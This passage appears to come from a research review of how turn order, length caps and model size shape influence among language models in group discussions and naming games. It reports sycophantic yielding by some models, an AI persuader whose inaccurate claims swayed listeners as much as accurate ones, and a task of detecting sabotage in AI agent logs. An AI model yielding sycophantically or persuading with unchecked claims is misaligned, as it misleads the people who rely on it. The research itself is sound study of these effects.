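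Sachdeva and van Nuenen conclude that inertia and sycophancy depend on the interaction and are not fixed traits of a model. The results for GPT-4.1 support this. The researchers rated the models on the simultaneous discussions with Elo, a scoring system from chess, and GPT-4.1 came first with 1544, ahead of Claude with 1517 and Gemini with 1438. But GPT-4.1 mostly followed Claude when Claude spoke first. A claim that a model dominates therefore has to specify the speaking rule and the other participants. The speaking rule doesn't explain everything, though, because Gemini yielded to GPT-4.1 both when they took turns and when they answered at the same time.

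Sachdeva and van Nuenen also repeated the simultaneous discussions with a prompt that made agreement as important as correctness. GPT-4.1 then changed its verdict five times as often as before with Claude and eighteen times as often with Gemini, though still less often than either partner did.

All three models date from early 2025, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen call them outdated because their developers have since released versions that reason at length before answering. They added runs with two open models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.1, but these runs do not cover the successors to the original three. They had already found that these three gave different verdicts from the older models in their earlier work, so the figures for GPT-4.1 may be a poor guide to current models.

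### The values behind the verdicts

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each message with up to five values from a list of 48. In the simultaneous discussions, GPT-4.1's messages more often cited personal autonomy, consent and honest communication. Claude's more often cited constructive dialogue and reconciliation, and Gemini's also tended to cite empathy.

The similarity between two messages is the number of values they share divided by the number of distinct values across both. In simultaneous discussions that moved from disagreement to agreement, similarity rose from 0.35 to 0.45 for GPT-4.1 and Claude, and from 0.27 to 0.42 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. When the models never agreed, it rose by only 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. Round-robin discussions generally showed the same pattern, with some variation where few discussions were left to compare.

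After changing a verdict, Claude and Gemini often cited GPT-4.1's values of personal liberty, which they had not mentioned in the first round. GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict, but when it did, it most often adopted empathy and understanding. Sachdeva and van Nuenen treat these adopted values as a sign of which arguments persuaded the model that switched. But a model that switches has to justify its new verdict, and its partner's reasons are already in the text, so it may cite them even if something else caused the switch.

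### Simultaneous answering as a remedy

Simultaneous answering removes the first speaker's advantage in the opening round, but it does not equalise influence. In these discussions, the model least likely to revise its answer had the advantage instead, and GPT-4.1 prevailed in nearly all of the disputes it settled with Gemini. An organiser who wants the first answers to count could take a vote on them before the models read one another's messages, but the models would then lose the chance to correct each other.

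Answering simultaneously can also delay agreement. GPT-4.1 and Gemini failed to agree on 17.4 percent of the dilemmas, and GPT-4.1 and Claude on 9.4 percent. When the prompt encouraged agreement, two models sometimes persuaded each other in the same round, so they swapped positions and still disagreed. With that prompt, the share of dilemmas on which the models agreed rose by ten percentage points for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, but only three for GPT-4.1 and Claude and one for Claude and Gemini.

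Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, compared four arrangements, using the same models and prompts in each. The three models were Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) each, and gpt-oss, with 20 billion. They estimated how 20 world events would affect a measure of US inflation, working on the events five times each, in two rounds.

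In the "within-round" arrangement, models spoke in turn and read only the current round's messages. In "cross-round", they read only the previous round's messages, as in simultaneous answering. The "rank-adaptive" arrangement was a version of cross-round in which a judge, Mistral 7B, scored the first-round messages. Higher-scoring models were more likely to speak early in the second round, and the lowest-scoring one had to stay silent. In the fourth arrangement, the models had no contact.

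Zargari Marandi measured three things. The peer-reference rate is the share of messages that name another participant and contain "agree", "disagree", "challenge" or "support". Argument diversity is the average share of words that two responses do not have in common. Consensus formation is the fall in the variance of the three forecasts between the first and the last round,

$$CF=\max\left(0,\;\min\left(1,\;1-\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{last}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{first}}}\right)\right),$$

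so a variance that falls from 4 to 1 gives 0.75, and one that rises gives 0.

| Arrangement | Peer-reference rate | Argument diversity | Consensus formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-round | 0.320 | 0.663 | 0.434 |
| Cross-round | 0.282 | 0.640 | 0.359 |
| Rank-adaptive | 0.256 | 0.639 | 0.647 |
| No contact | none possible | 0.717 | 0.325 |

None of the differences between the within-round and cross-round conditions was statistically significant. Reading any peers' messages made the models' wording more alike, but which round the messages came from hardly mattered. The apparent conflict with the dilemma study may arise because Zargari Marandi shuffled the speaking order, and averaging over orders can hide large effects. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round about 90 percent of the time in one order and 40 percent in the other. The average is 65 percent, almost exactly their rate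 when they answered simultaneously.

The rank-adaptive arrangement scored significantly higher on consensus formation than the other three, but this is weak evidence that the models persuaded each other. Models that had no contact still scored 0.325, because the measure counts chance decreases in variance but records chance increases as zero. Silencing a participant whose forecast was the outlier may also reduce the variance. Zargari Marandi did not measure whose forecast the others moved towards, so the results don't show whether the largest model gained influence.

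### Letting models choose when to speak

An organiser can also let the participants decide when to speak. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) had models bid for the next turn in group discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle with cards. A bid of 1 or 2 meant passing, 3 was an ordinary request to speak, and 4 or 5 was an urgent one. Models with a better answer than the majority's bid somewhat higher than the others, but their average bid was only 2.2, close to passing. Bids differed much more between model families, so under this rule a model from a family that habitually bids high would get more turns whether or not its answer was better.

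Bids measure how eagerly a model seeks a turn, not how much influence it has, so researchers would have to measure influence as well to find out whether self-chosen turns help or restrain a strong model. Other work in 2026 also concentrates on the decision to speak. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026) compares assigned turns with letting simulated people speak when they are willing to, and examines whether that willingness follows from their private assessment of the conversation. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) studies timing in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. A Werewolf player may stay silent to hide something, whereas silence in a cooperative discussion usually means that the participant has nothing useful to add.

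## Limits on message length

Besides setting when each model writes, a discussion's rules can cap how much it writes per turn. A cap should most hurt a model that persuades by giving many reasons. A direct test would put strong and weak models in one group and run the same questions under several caps, changing nothing else. None of the studies described here did this, so their evidence on caps is indirect. The closest experiment cut the length of an AI's messages by about four fifths, but the AI was addressing people rather than other models.

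### A persuasive AI at human length and speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener rated a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for the statement, and rated it again. They took strict turns, usually about six each. The fourth experiment measured donations to charity. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did.

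The debaters and the AI took equal turns, but a debater's message averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To narrow this gap in the second experiment, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters another eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The researchers also added a constrained version of the AI, which wrote messages about as long as the debaters' and waited about as long before sending them.

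| Persuader | Words per message | Delay in seconds | Turns per conversation | Checkable claims per conversation | Rise in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | 37 | 13.8 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | about 5 | 9.7 |

(The rises for the two versions of the AI and the debaters' claim count follow from differences that Hackenburg and colleagues report.)

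The constrained AI did no better than the coached debaters, but it kept about 70 percent of its persuasive effect with less than a fifth of the words. If a cap worked the same way in a discussion among models, it would reduce a strong model's advantage but leave most of its persuasiveness intact.

One reason may be that the AI made more claims per word under the constraint. Multiplying words per message by turns gives about 1,900 words per conversation without the constraint and 350 with it, a fall of more than 80 percent, while the number of claims fell by only about two thirds. The constrained AI also wrote more in total than the coached debaters, about 350 words compared with 280, because its conversations had more turns. A cap on message length equalises how much participants write only if they also get the same number of turns.

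The researchers found that they could not control length just by asking. When they told the models to stay near a target, some regularly wrote more and others less. They therefore reset each model's target every day, using

$$\ell_t=\frac{\bar E-p_t\,\bar M_t}{1-p_t},$$

where $\bar E$ is the debaters' average message length, $\bar M_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If the debaters averaged 51 words and the model averaged 61 over the first half, its next target would be 41. This method brings the average into line by the end but lets single messages run over, so it is looser than a true message cap.

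Hackenburg and colleagues both slowed the AI and shortened its messages, so they cannot say how much of the 4.2-point loss came from each change. The coaching affects the tie with the debaters but not this comparison, which is between two versions of the AI. A person who receives 294 words within a second may not stop to think of objections, but a model reads only finished messages, so the delay makes no difference to it. Only the part of the loss that came from length could carry over to a discussion among models.

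### Claims, words and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it delivered. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words. The listeners' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI had to write less, its ratings for argument strength and for how much listeners had learned each fell by about 12 points, while those for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7.

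The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation, however. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive than they were. Coaching raised the debaters' claim count by 54 percent but their persuasiveness by only one point, which was not a statistically significant change.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and listeners could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. If models respond to claims in the same way, a length cap would restrain a strong model as much when it is right as when it is wrong. The cap would reduce the model's influence without making the group better at choosing when to follow it.

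### Longer arguments and model judges

A length limit can also protect a model reading the discussion from being swayed by length itself. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models read a story and argued over three rounds for different answers to a question about it. A judge that had not read the story, either a person or another model, then chose an answer. The researchers tried several word limits and found that debaters with more room to write earned higher Elo ratings from model judges. They called this a bias towards long arguments. But a longer argument may contain more evidence, and the researchers acknowledged that the bias was difficult to separate from the quality of the arguments.

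Khan and colleagues responded with a strict word limit. If a debater's draft broke the limit, the program discarded it and prompted the debater for another. Unlike daily targets, this controls the length of every message, and it avoids cutting arguments off. With the same limit on both sides, neither debater can win by writing more, though one may still be better at choosing evidence.

Their model judges included GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, all now long out of date. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here repeats the comparison, so they don't show whether newer models still favour longer arguments. Recent evidence suggests that length matters less to participants, since the extraversion prompts in Xu and colleagues' round-robin lengthened messages but did not consistently increase influence. But judges may respond differently to a long argument because, unlike participants,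 they have no answer of their own to defend. A model can also dominate with one-word messages, as in the naming game described in the next section.

### Discussions in a few words per message

Models can hold a useful discussion with a very tight cap on message length. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, copied the conditions of earlier experiments in which people discussed questions in an online chat room, in messages of about seven words. Each group had three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which each spoke once per round, in random order, for up to ten rounds. The prompt set a target of about ten tokens per message and a maximum of 66, the length of the longest message in the human chats. For football forecasts, which required a team and a probability, the target was 20 tokens and the maximum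 80.

The cap applied only to the messages the models sent each other. Before the discussion, each model wrote its answer with a justification of up to 200 tokens, or 250 for football. It could reread this note on every turn but could not see the others' notes. It could also use up to 900 tokens of private reasoning before it wrote.

The groups counted plastic disks in photographs of a jar, judged whether a conference had accepted a machine-learning paper, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast World Cup results. On all four tasks, the answer a group agreed on was more accurate on average than the mean of its members' initial answers. For sabotage, this comparison covers only the records that contained it, because the models already did well on the harmless ones. The improvement on the disks was modest. A typical estimate was off by a factor of about 2.8 before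 discussion and about 2.5 after, where a factor of 2 means guessing double or half the true number.

Even very short messages seem to have conveyed more than the disk counts alone. The models improved less when they saw each other's counts and revised their own without talking than when they talked. Extra turns to think do not explain the gain, because groups of three copies of one model followed the same procedure and their consensus was no more accurate than the average of their initial answers.

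Even with the cap, 1,241 of 1,244 mixed groups reached a consensus within ten rounds. After discussing the sabotage records, each model was free to give any rating in private, and 417 of 447 ratings matched the group's answer exactly. A model that writes only a few words at a time can still persuade the others or be persuaded by them.

As in the earlier human experiments, the consensus of small groups of models was more accurate than the average of independent answers. But Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues ran no human groups on these four tasks, so they cannot say whether models gain more from discussion or agree more readily than people do.

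Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues chose three models of comparable capability, but on most tasks one model was clearly the best. Gemini's own answers were more accurate than the groups' answers on the disk and football tasks, and Claude's were more accurate on the conference-paper task. They call this "expert dominance", meaning that the best member outperforms the group. This is almost the opposite of the problem of one member having too much influence, because these groups would have done better if they had followed their best member more closely. Choosing that member in advance would have been difficult, since Gemini was the least accurate of the three at spotting sabotage.

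The cap may have left the best model too few words to show why it was right, or the other two models may have pulled the group away from the best model's answer regardless of length. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because the researchers did not vary the cap within a task. They also did not measure whose initial answer prevailed.

### Facts lost in discussion

Short messages may also cause the group to lose information. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each participant some of the facts about a disputed case and tracked which facts survived the discussion. The cases were 1,044 news stories and 710 personal conflicts from "Am I the Asshole", the Reddit community that Sachdeva and van Nuenen also used. GPT-5 broke each case into short factual statements and marked a statement as critical if omitting it could change how someone judged the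 case. Human checkers agreed with about 77 percent of these labels.

The participants in a group usually all ran on the same model. Each began with a share of the facts and an assigned answer of yes or no, wrote a post that was supposed to include all of its facts, and then revised the post over three rounds. A fact counted as surviving if at least one participant's latest message still contained it. The table gives the results for groups in which everyone read everyone else's posts. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which each model briefly described 100 news articles.

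| Model | Critical facts left, personal conflicts (percent) | Critical facts left, news (percent) | Average length of a brief news summary (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5 | 32.2 | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7 | 64.8 | 146 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3 | 71.5 | 133 |

The largest loss, about 72 percent of the critical facts, occurred when copies of GPT-4.1 discussed the news and each copy read only its neighbours' messages.

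Wan and colleagues did not vary message length or set a word limit, but they asked for "one coherent paragraph" at each revision, which loosely limited length. GPT-4.1 wrote the shortest summaries and lost the most facts, which Wan and colleagues treat as a clue, but not proof, that a habit of condensing contributes to the loss. The other two models fit this pattern less well, since Qwen wrote shorter summaries than Gemini but kept more facts.

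Most of the loss came from reading other participants' messages. When copies of GPT-4.1 revised their posts about the news for three rounds without reading anyone else's, the group lost 19.2 percent of the critical facts, compared with 67.8 percent in the full discussion. A participant that reads several other posts has more to respond to in the same paragraph. The facts that survived were on average more general than those that were lost, which suggests that participants made room by dropping details. A tighter cap could make this worse, but measuring the effect would require an experiment with different caps.

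The set-up also made the losses hard to repair. After the first post, each participant's prompt contained its own previous message and the messages it had received, but not its original list of facts. Once a fact was missing from all of these messages, no participant had a copy of it. The models in Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' chat rooms kept their private notes throughout. An organiser who wants short messages could also let participants keep their notes, so that they can bring up facts later that they had no room for at first. Neither study tested whether such notes prevent the loss.

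Losing facts can affect the group's judgment. GPT-5 judged that the facts that survived three rounds would have given a reader a seriously wrong impression in 64.5 percent of the personal conflicts and 58.4 percent of the news stories. In another test, groups reached the wrong verdict on 19.2 percent of clear-cut personal conflicts that a single model with all the facts had judged correctly. That comparison favours the single model, because the researchers selected only conflicts it got right, so the groups could not outperform it.

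Wan and colleagues also told participants to be stubborn. The participants disagreed for longer but retained hardly any more of the facts, so a participant can keep its answer while losing the reasons for it.

One group combined GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which differ clearly in capability. After three rounds of discussing the news, it had kept 35.7 percent of the critical facts, hardly more than the groups made only of GPT-4.1. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8 percent. The researchers again used the same request for a paragraph, and they do not report whether the strongest model's facts lasted longer than the others'.

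### The number of messages a model reads

The effect of a message also depends on how many others arrive with it. In Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, "message capacity" means how many of the other participants' messages a model reads. Fukushima put 31,824 queries to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, asking it to judge claims about climate after reading up to twelve messages. Leaving aside queries that reminded the model of its current answer, its probability of choosing the correct side was approximately

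$$P=\sigma\!\left(c+\frac{\beta_T\,l+\beta_F\,(k-l)}{1+0.9k}\right),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of messages, $l$ is the number that support the correct side, and $c$ is the model's leaning before it reads any of them. The weight $\beta_T$ is positive and $\beta_F$ negative, so messages pull the model towards whichever side they support. The division by $1+0.9k$ makes each message count for less as the inbox grows. (A formula with an exponential decline fitted the data about equally well.)

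A message's weight declines steeply as the inbox grows. In separate estimates for each inbox size, a message on the correct side had a weight of 2.11 when it was the only one, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by about 8, and 0.23 when it was one of twelve, multiplying them by about 1.3. According to the formula, twelve messages that all agree have a combined weight only about twice that of a single message.

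Fukushima varied the number of messages but not their length. Since more messages also mean more text, the experiment doesn't show whether the number of messages or the amount of text makes each message count for less. If it is the number, a participant could get around a length cap by splitting a long argument into several short messages, each of which would carry some weight. A rule of one message per turn would prevent this.

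Fukushima then tested whether reading fewer messages would keep a group from agreeing on a wrong answer. The formula predicted that groups of 32 copies of the model could no longer agree on a wrong answer if each copy read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 messages. The prediction failed. When at most a quarter of the copies started out correct, the group ended up wrong in 98 percent of runs with about ten messages per reader and in 75 percent with fewer than four. Even when three quarters started out correct, the correct side won in only 28 to 45 percent of runs.

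The main reason was that this model tended to affirm any claim it was given, and the claims in the test were false. When Fukushima reworded the claims to be true, nearly all the copies ended up on the correct side. A second small model, Qwen3 8B, behaved much more as the calculation predicted, and a single-model test of the larger Llama 3.3 70B found no such bias towards affirming. In the Llama 3.1 groups, all 32 participants were copies of one model and leaned the same way, so reading fewer of each other's messages did little to correct them.

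## Equal turns and unequal influence in a naming game

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) had language models exchange messages of one meaningless word, about as short as a message cap could make them. A program drew the speakers at random, so all participants had the same number of turns on average, and none of them could argue. In all seven model families tested, the strongest model's word still became the group's word more often than any other.

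The experiment is a naming game, in which participants meet in pairs and tell each other what they call an object until the whole population uses the same name. Researchers have used such games since the 1990s to study how a shared vocabulary can arise without anyone in charge.

### The rules of the game

In the main experiment, 24 participants ran on three models from one family, eight on each. In the Claude games, for example, the models were Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each participant's memory held the last 20 labels it had heard, and the labels were random five-letter strings such as "fmhja". Before a game, the researchers filled the memories of all the Opus participants with one label, the Sonnet participants' with a second and the Haiku participants' with a third.

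The program then picked a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker received a prompt containing the three allowed labels, in shuffled order, and its memory. It replied with one label, which replaced the oldest one in the listener's memory. The speaker's memory stayed the same. Each round had 24 of these interactions, and a game lasted at most 60 rounds. On average, each model therefore produced a third of the messages, all of the same length.

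According to the prompt, both players were choosing a label for the same thing. The prompt contained no instruction to agree, offered no reward and did not identify the other participants. No label was correct, so knowledge could not help.

A model might still be biased toward one string over another. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, found strong biases of this kind when the labels were single letters. A population of Llama 3.1 70B agents that all started with "Q" switched immediately to "M". Minegishi and colleagues therefore used several sets of meaningless strings and rotated them so that each model started with each string equally often. They ran 108 games per family.

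When all participants run on the same model, the winning label in a small population is largely a matter of luck. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains that a speaker without a preference has to pick some label, which the listener stores as evidence and later repeats to others. An arbitrary choice can spread this way until everyone agrees on it. In larger populations these chance effects average out, and a slight preference shared by all the copies can decide the result. When eight copies of GPT-4o chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run, but with 800 copies "Cat" won consistently. In a mixed population with three labels, each label should win about a third of the games if the participants' models make no difference.

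### Which model's label won

In all seven model families (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude, Gemini, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 2.5), the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's least often. "Strongest" means the model with the best scores on standard tests or, in the three open-weight families (Gemma 4 and the two Qwens, whose parameters are public), the largest model. The largest Gemma model accounted for a third of the participants and messages, but its label won 78 percent of the games. In the open-weight families, the smallest model's label won 7 to 9 percent.

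In typical games, the memories of all three groups became mixed before the whole population drifted towards the strong model's label. The strong participants therefore did not win by refusing to take in other labels.

Minegishi and colleagues also held 48 games with two labels, in which 12 participants ran on a larger model and 12 on a smaller one from the same family. By chance alone, each side would win half of the games.

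| Models | Games won by the larger model's label, memory of 6 (percent) | Memory of 20 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 67 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 | 81 | not reported |
| Gemma 4 31B and E4B | 67 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B and 35B | 83 | 85 |

(For the Gemma pair with the short memory, the paper also gives a figure of 73 percent.)

A longer memory helped the larger model in the open-weight families, but not in the GPT-5 pair. The effect was clearest in the three-model Gemma games with 24 participants, where the largest model's label won 42 percent of games with a memory of six and 83 percent with a memory of 20. Chance probably plays a larger part when memories are short, because one message replaces a sixth of a six-message memory but only a twentieth of a 20-message one. The largest Gemma model also led in games with three participants, one per model, winning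 50 percent with a memory of six and 72 percent with a memory of 40. Each figure for these smaller games comes from only 36 games.

The advantage nearly disappeared when the models were about the same size. In a population of Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B, the three labels won 39, 36 and 25 percent of the games. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that a model dominates mainly when the models differ substantially in size, which they treat as a difference in capability.

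But these three models are not equally capable. On MMLU-Pro, the test of academic subjects that Xu and colleagues also used, the developers report 85.2 percent for Gemma 4 31B and 69.0 percent for Qwen 2.5 32B. This 16-point gap is as wide as the one between the largest and smallest Gemma models, yet neither model dominated. Qwen 3.5 122B is only 1.4 points more accurate than the 35B version, but it won 83 percent of their games. In this game, size, or something that usually comes with it, seems to matter more than accuracy. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a single mixture of families and from scores that the developers reported themselves.

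### Assertion strength

Minegishi and colleagues explain the results by how consistently each model repeats the majority of its own memory. Suppose there are two labels, and one of them fills a share $m$ of a participant's memory. The probability $x$ that the participant says this label is approximately

$$x=m+w\,m(1-m)(2m-1),$$

where $w$ is the model's assertion strength. If $w$ is zero, a participant whose memory is 60 percent "fmhja" says "fmhja" 60 percent of the time. If $w$ is positive, it says the majority label more often than its share of memory. With the strength of the smallest Gemma model, 2.52, the figure rises to 72 percent, and with that of the largest, 3.44, to 77 percent.

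Such a small difference can decide a game. Suppose half the participants use the largest Gemma model and half use the smallest, each half starts with its own label, and the labels have mixed until each participant's memory is 60 percent its own starting label and 40 percent the other. Both labels are then equally common in memory overall. But the large model's participants say their label 77 percent of the time, and the small model's participants say it 28 percent of the time, so it makes up about 52 percent of the messages. Those messages become the next memories, which puts the large model's label slightly ahead and makes every participant a little more likely to repeat it.

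To estimate the strengths, the researchers replayed the records of the games and compared each label spoken with the speaker's memory at that moment. They accounted separately for a tendency to repeat the label heard last. The estimate of this tendency was the same for the largest and smallest Gemma models, so it does not explain why the largest beat the smallest.

| Model | Assertion strength | MMLU-Pro accuracy (percent) |
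|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.44 | 85.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3.19 | 82.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.52 | 69.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 2.91 | 86.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 1.55 | 85.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.22 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.01 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.92 | 63.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 56.3 |

Within each family, assertion strength rises with both size and accuracy. Between families, a more accurate model can have lower assertion strength. For example, Qwen 3.5 9B is far more accurate than Qwen 2.5 32B, but its assertion strength is close to zero.

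The formula works only for fairly mixed memories. With a strength of 3.44 and a memory that is 80 percent one label, it gives a probability of 113 percent. The strengths are therefore best read as a rough summary of how steeply a model favours the majority label.

### From one participant to the whole population

To describe the population, Minegishi and colleagues borrow the idea of an energy landscape from physics. The state of the group is like a ball that tends to roll downhill, and each valley is a state in which everyone uses the same label. The height of the landscape is

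$$E=-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k w_{c(k)}\,\bar{x}_k^{\,2}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the probability of saying label $k$, averaged over all participants. The model that started with label $k$ is $c(k)$, and $w_{c(k)}$ is its assertion strength. The sum runs over all labels.

When everyone says label $k$, $\bar{x}_k$ is 1 and the energy is $-w_{c(k)}/2$. For the three Gemma models, the energy minima are −1.72, −1.59 and −1.26, and the lowest belongs to the largest model. If all the strengths were equal, the minima would be equally deep and chance would determine the winner, as in Tanaka's populations.

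The group moves downhill according to the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory:

$$\frac{d\bar{x}_k}{d\tau}=(F_k-F_{\text{avg}})\,\bar{x}_k.$$

The left side is the rate at which label $k$'s share grows or shrinks. Time, $\tau$, is the number of rounds divided by the length of the memory, so one unit is roughly the time it takes to replace the whole memory. $F_k$, which is analogous to fitness in evolution, is the label's share multiplied by the assertion strength of the model that started with it, or $w_{c(k)}\bar{x}_k$. $F_{\text{avg}}$ is the average fitness of all the labels, weighted by share. A label spreads when its fitness is above this average. Because a label's fitness increases with its share, a label that gets ahead tends to gain more share.

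With two labels the equation becomes simple. Let $p$ be the share of the largest Gemma model's label and $1-p$ the share of the smallest model's label. Then

$$\frac{dp}{d\tau}=p(1-p)\,\big[3.44\,p-2.52\,(1-p)\big].$$

The bracket is zero when $p=2.52/(3.44+2.52)$, or about 42 percent. The large model's label grows above that share and shrinks below it. Starting from an even split, the label's share initially grows by about 11.5 percentage points per unit of time. The rate triples to about 35 points by the time the share reaches 70 percent.

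A group that starts evenly split is only slightly past the crest. Its energy is −0.745, compared with −0.727 at the crest and −1.72 at the bottom of the large model's valley. A short run of random pairings that favours the small model can push the group back over the crest, so under the equation the large model is more likely to win but not certain to. The calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the 67 or 90 percent in the two-label games, because it uses strengths from games with three labels and leaves out the echo.

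Because of the threshold, the number of participants using each model also matters. In Xu and colleagues' round-robin, one strong model faced two copies of a weak one. If they had the assertion strengths of the two Gemma models and could exchange only labels, the strong model's label would start at 33 percent, below the threshold, and would tend to lose. The strong model would need more than twice the weak model's assertion strength for its label to start above the threshold. Yet Xu and colleagues' strong models won most of the disagreements on average, even when they spoke last. This may be because participants could give reasons and the questions had correct answers. Minegishi and colleagues always used equal numbers of each model, so their games do not test a strong model in the minority.

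### How well the explanation holds up

In all nine same-family pairs of open-weight models, the model with the higher assertion strength also had the higher win rate. The equation's predictions for each round correlated moderately with what happened, at 0.65 for Gemma and slightly less for the two Qwens. The energy fell in about 85 percent of rounds.

Minegishi and colleagues estimated the models' strengths from these same games, so, as they acknowledge, the results show that their account is consistent but not that it can predict new outcomes. A stronger test would measure a model's strength in isolation and then predict which label wins. The researchers gave 18 models artificial memories outside the game and found that all of them said a label more often when it filled more of the memory. But they did not use those measurements to predict winners, and they describe doing so as an open question.

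The explanation also has no direct support in the four commercial families. The same estimation method did not distinguish the large model from the medium one in those families, even though the large model's label won more often. Something other than assertion strength may explain those wins, or the method may be too coarse to detect a difference in it.

A further weakness is the assumption that a label always spreads with the strength of the model that started with it. As a label spreads, other models use it too, and a large model repeats whichever label is most common in its memory, even a rival's. In the games that the smallest model won, the energy fell in only 42 to 72 percent of rounds. A version that applies each participant's strength to the labels it is currently using fitted those games better, but it makes every valley equally deep, so it no longer explains why the strongest model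 usually wins. The strong model's advantage may therefore arise mostly in the early and middle stages, while each group's memory still favours its own label.

### The conjecture about in-context learning

Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models repeat the majority more consistently because they are better at in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text in its prompt without further training. The memory is a list of examples, and answering with its most common label is a simple case of following a pattern. Earlier research did find that larger models are better at in-context learning. But Minegishi and colleagues did not measure that ability in their own models and compare it with assertion strength, so the link remains a conjecture.

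Two other experiments offer some support for the idea that more capable models follow majorities more consistently. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) showed models a list of the other participants' opinions on an arbitrary choice between two options. They measured how strongly each model followed the majority with a number they call the majority force, which is zero for a model that answers at random. The more capable models had a higher majority force. In groups of 50, copies of GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agreed every time, and copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency among nine newer models. Each group in both experiments contained copies of a single model, so the results don't show that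 following majorities gives capable models influence over weaker ones. In a separate naming game, described in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), Qwen 2.5 7B was by far the slowest model to settle on a name, which fits its low assertion strength.

De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, found that consistency did not increase with model size. They asked the listener, "Do we add w to the list?" When the word was already on the list, Mistral 7B said yes almost every time. Phi-3 14B, which is twice as large, said yes about 75 percent of the time at the least random setting and 30 percent at the most random. De Nobili and colleagues counted a no as a failure to recognise a shared word, but no is also a sensible answer when the word is already on the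 list. The result may therefore reflect how the two models interpreted the question. The two models also come from different developers, whereas Minegishi and colleagues compared sizes within one family.

If a strong model's advantage does come from following majorities, the same habit could make it yield when it is outnumbered. Participants using the model would repeat their own label only while that label fills most of their memory. After enough messages from a larger group, they would repeat the rival label just as consistently. The habit may therefore help a strong model only if enough participants use that model at the start.

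### What speaking rules leave untouched

The strongest model had more influence in these games because its participants repeated the majority name in their memories more consistently, not because they had more turns, more words or a better case. No message cap can remove that advantage, because the messages are already as short as possible and speaking turns are already equal on average. A group choosing a file format or a variable name could likewise end up with its strongest member's choice. Minegishi and colleagues point out that agents often have to settle conventions of this kind, where agreement is no sign of quality.

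The organiser could instead change how many participants run on each model, or how much of the earlier exchange they can read. Shorter memories reduced the largest Gemma model's lead, but they would also remove information that some discussions need. Dominance may do no harm in a group choosing a file format.

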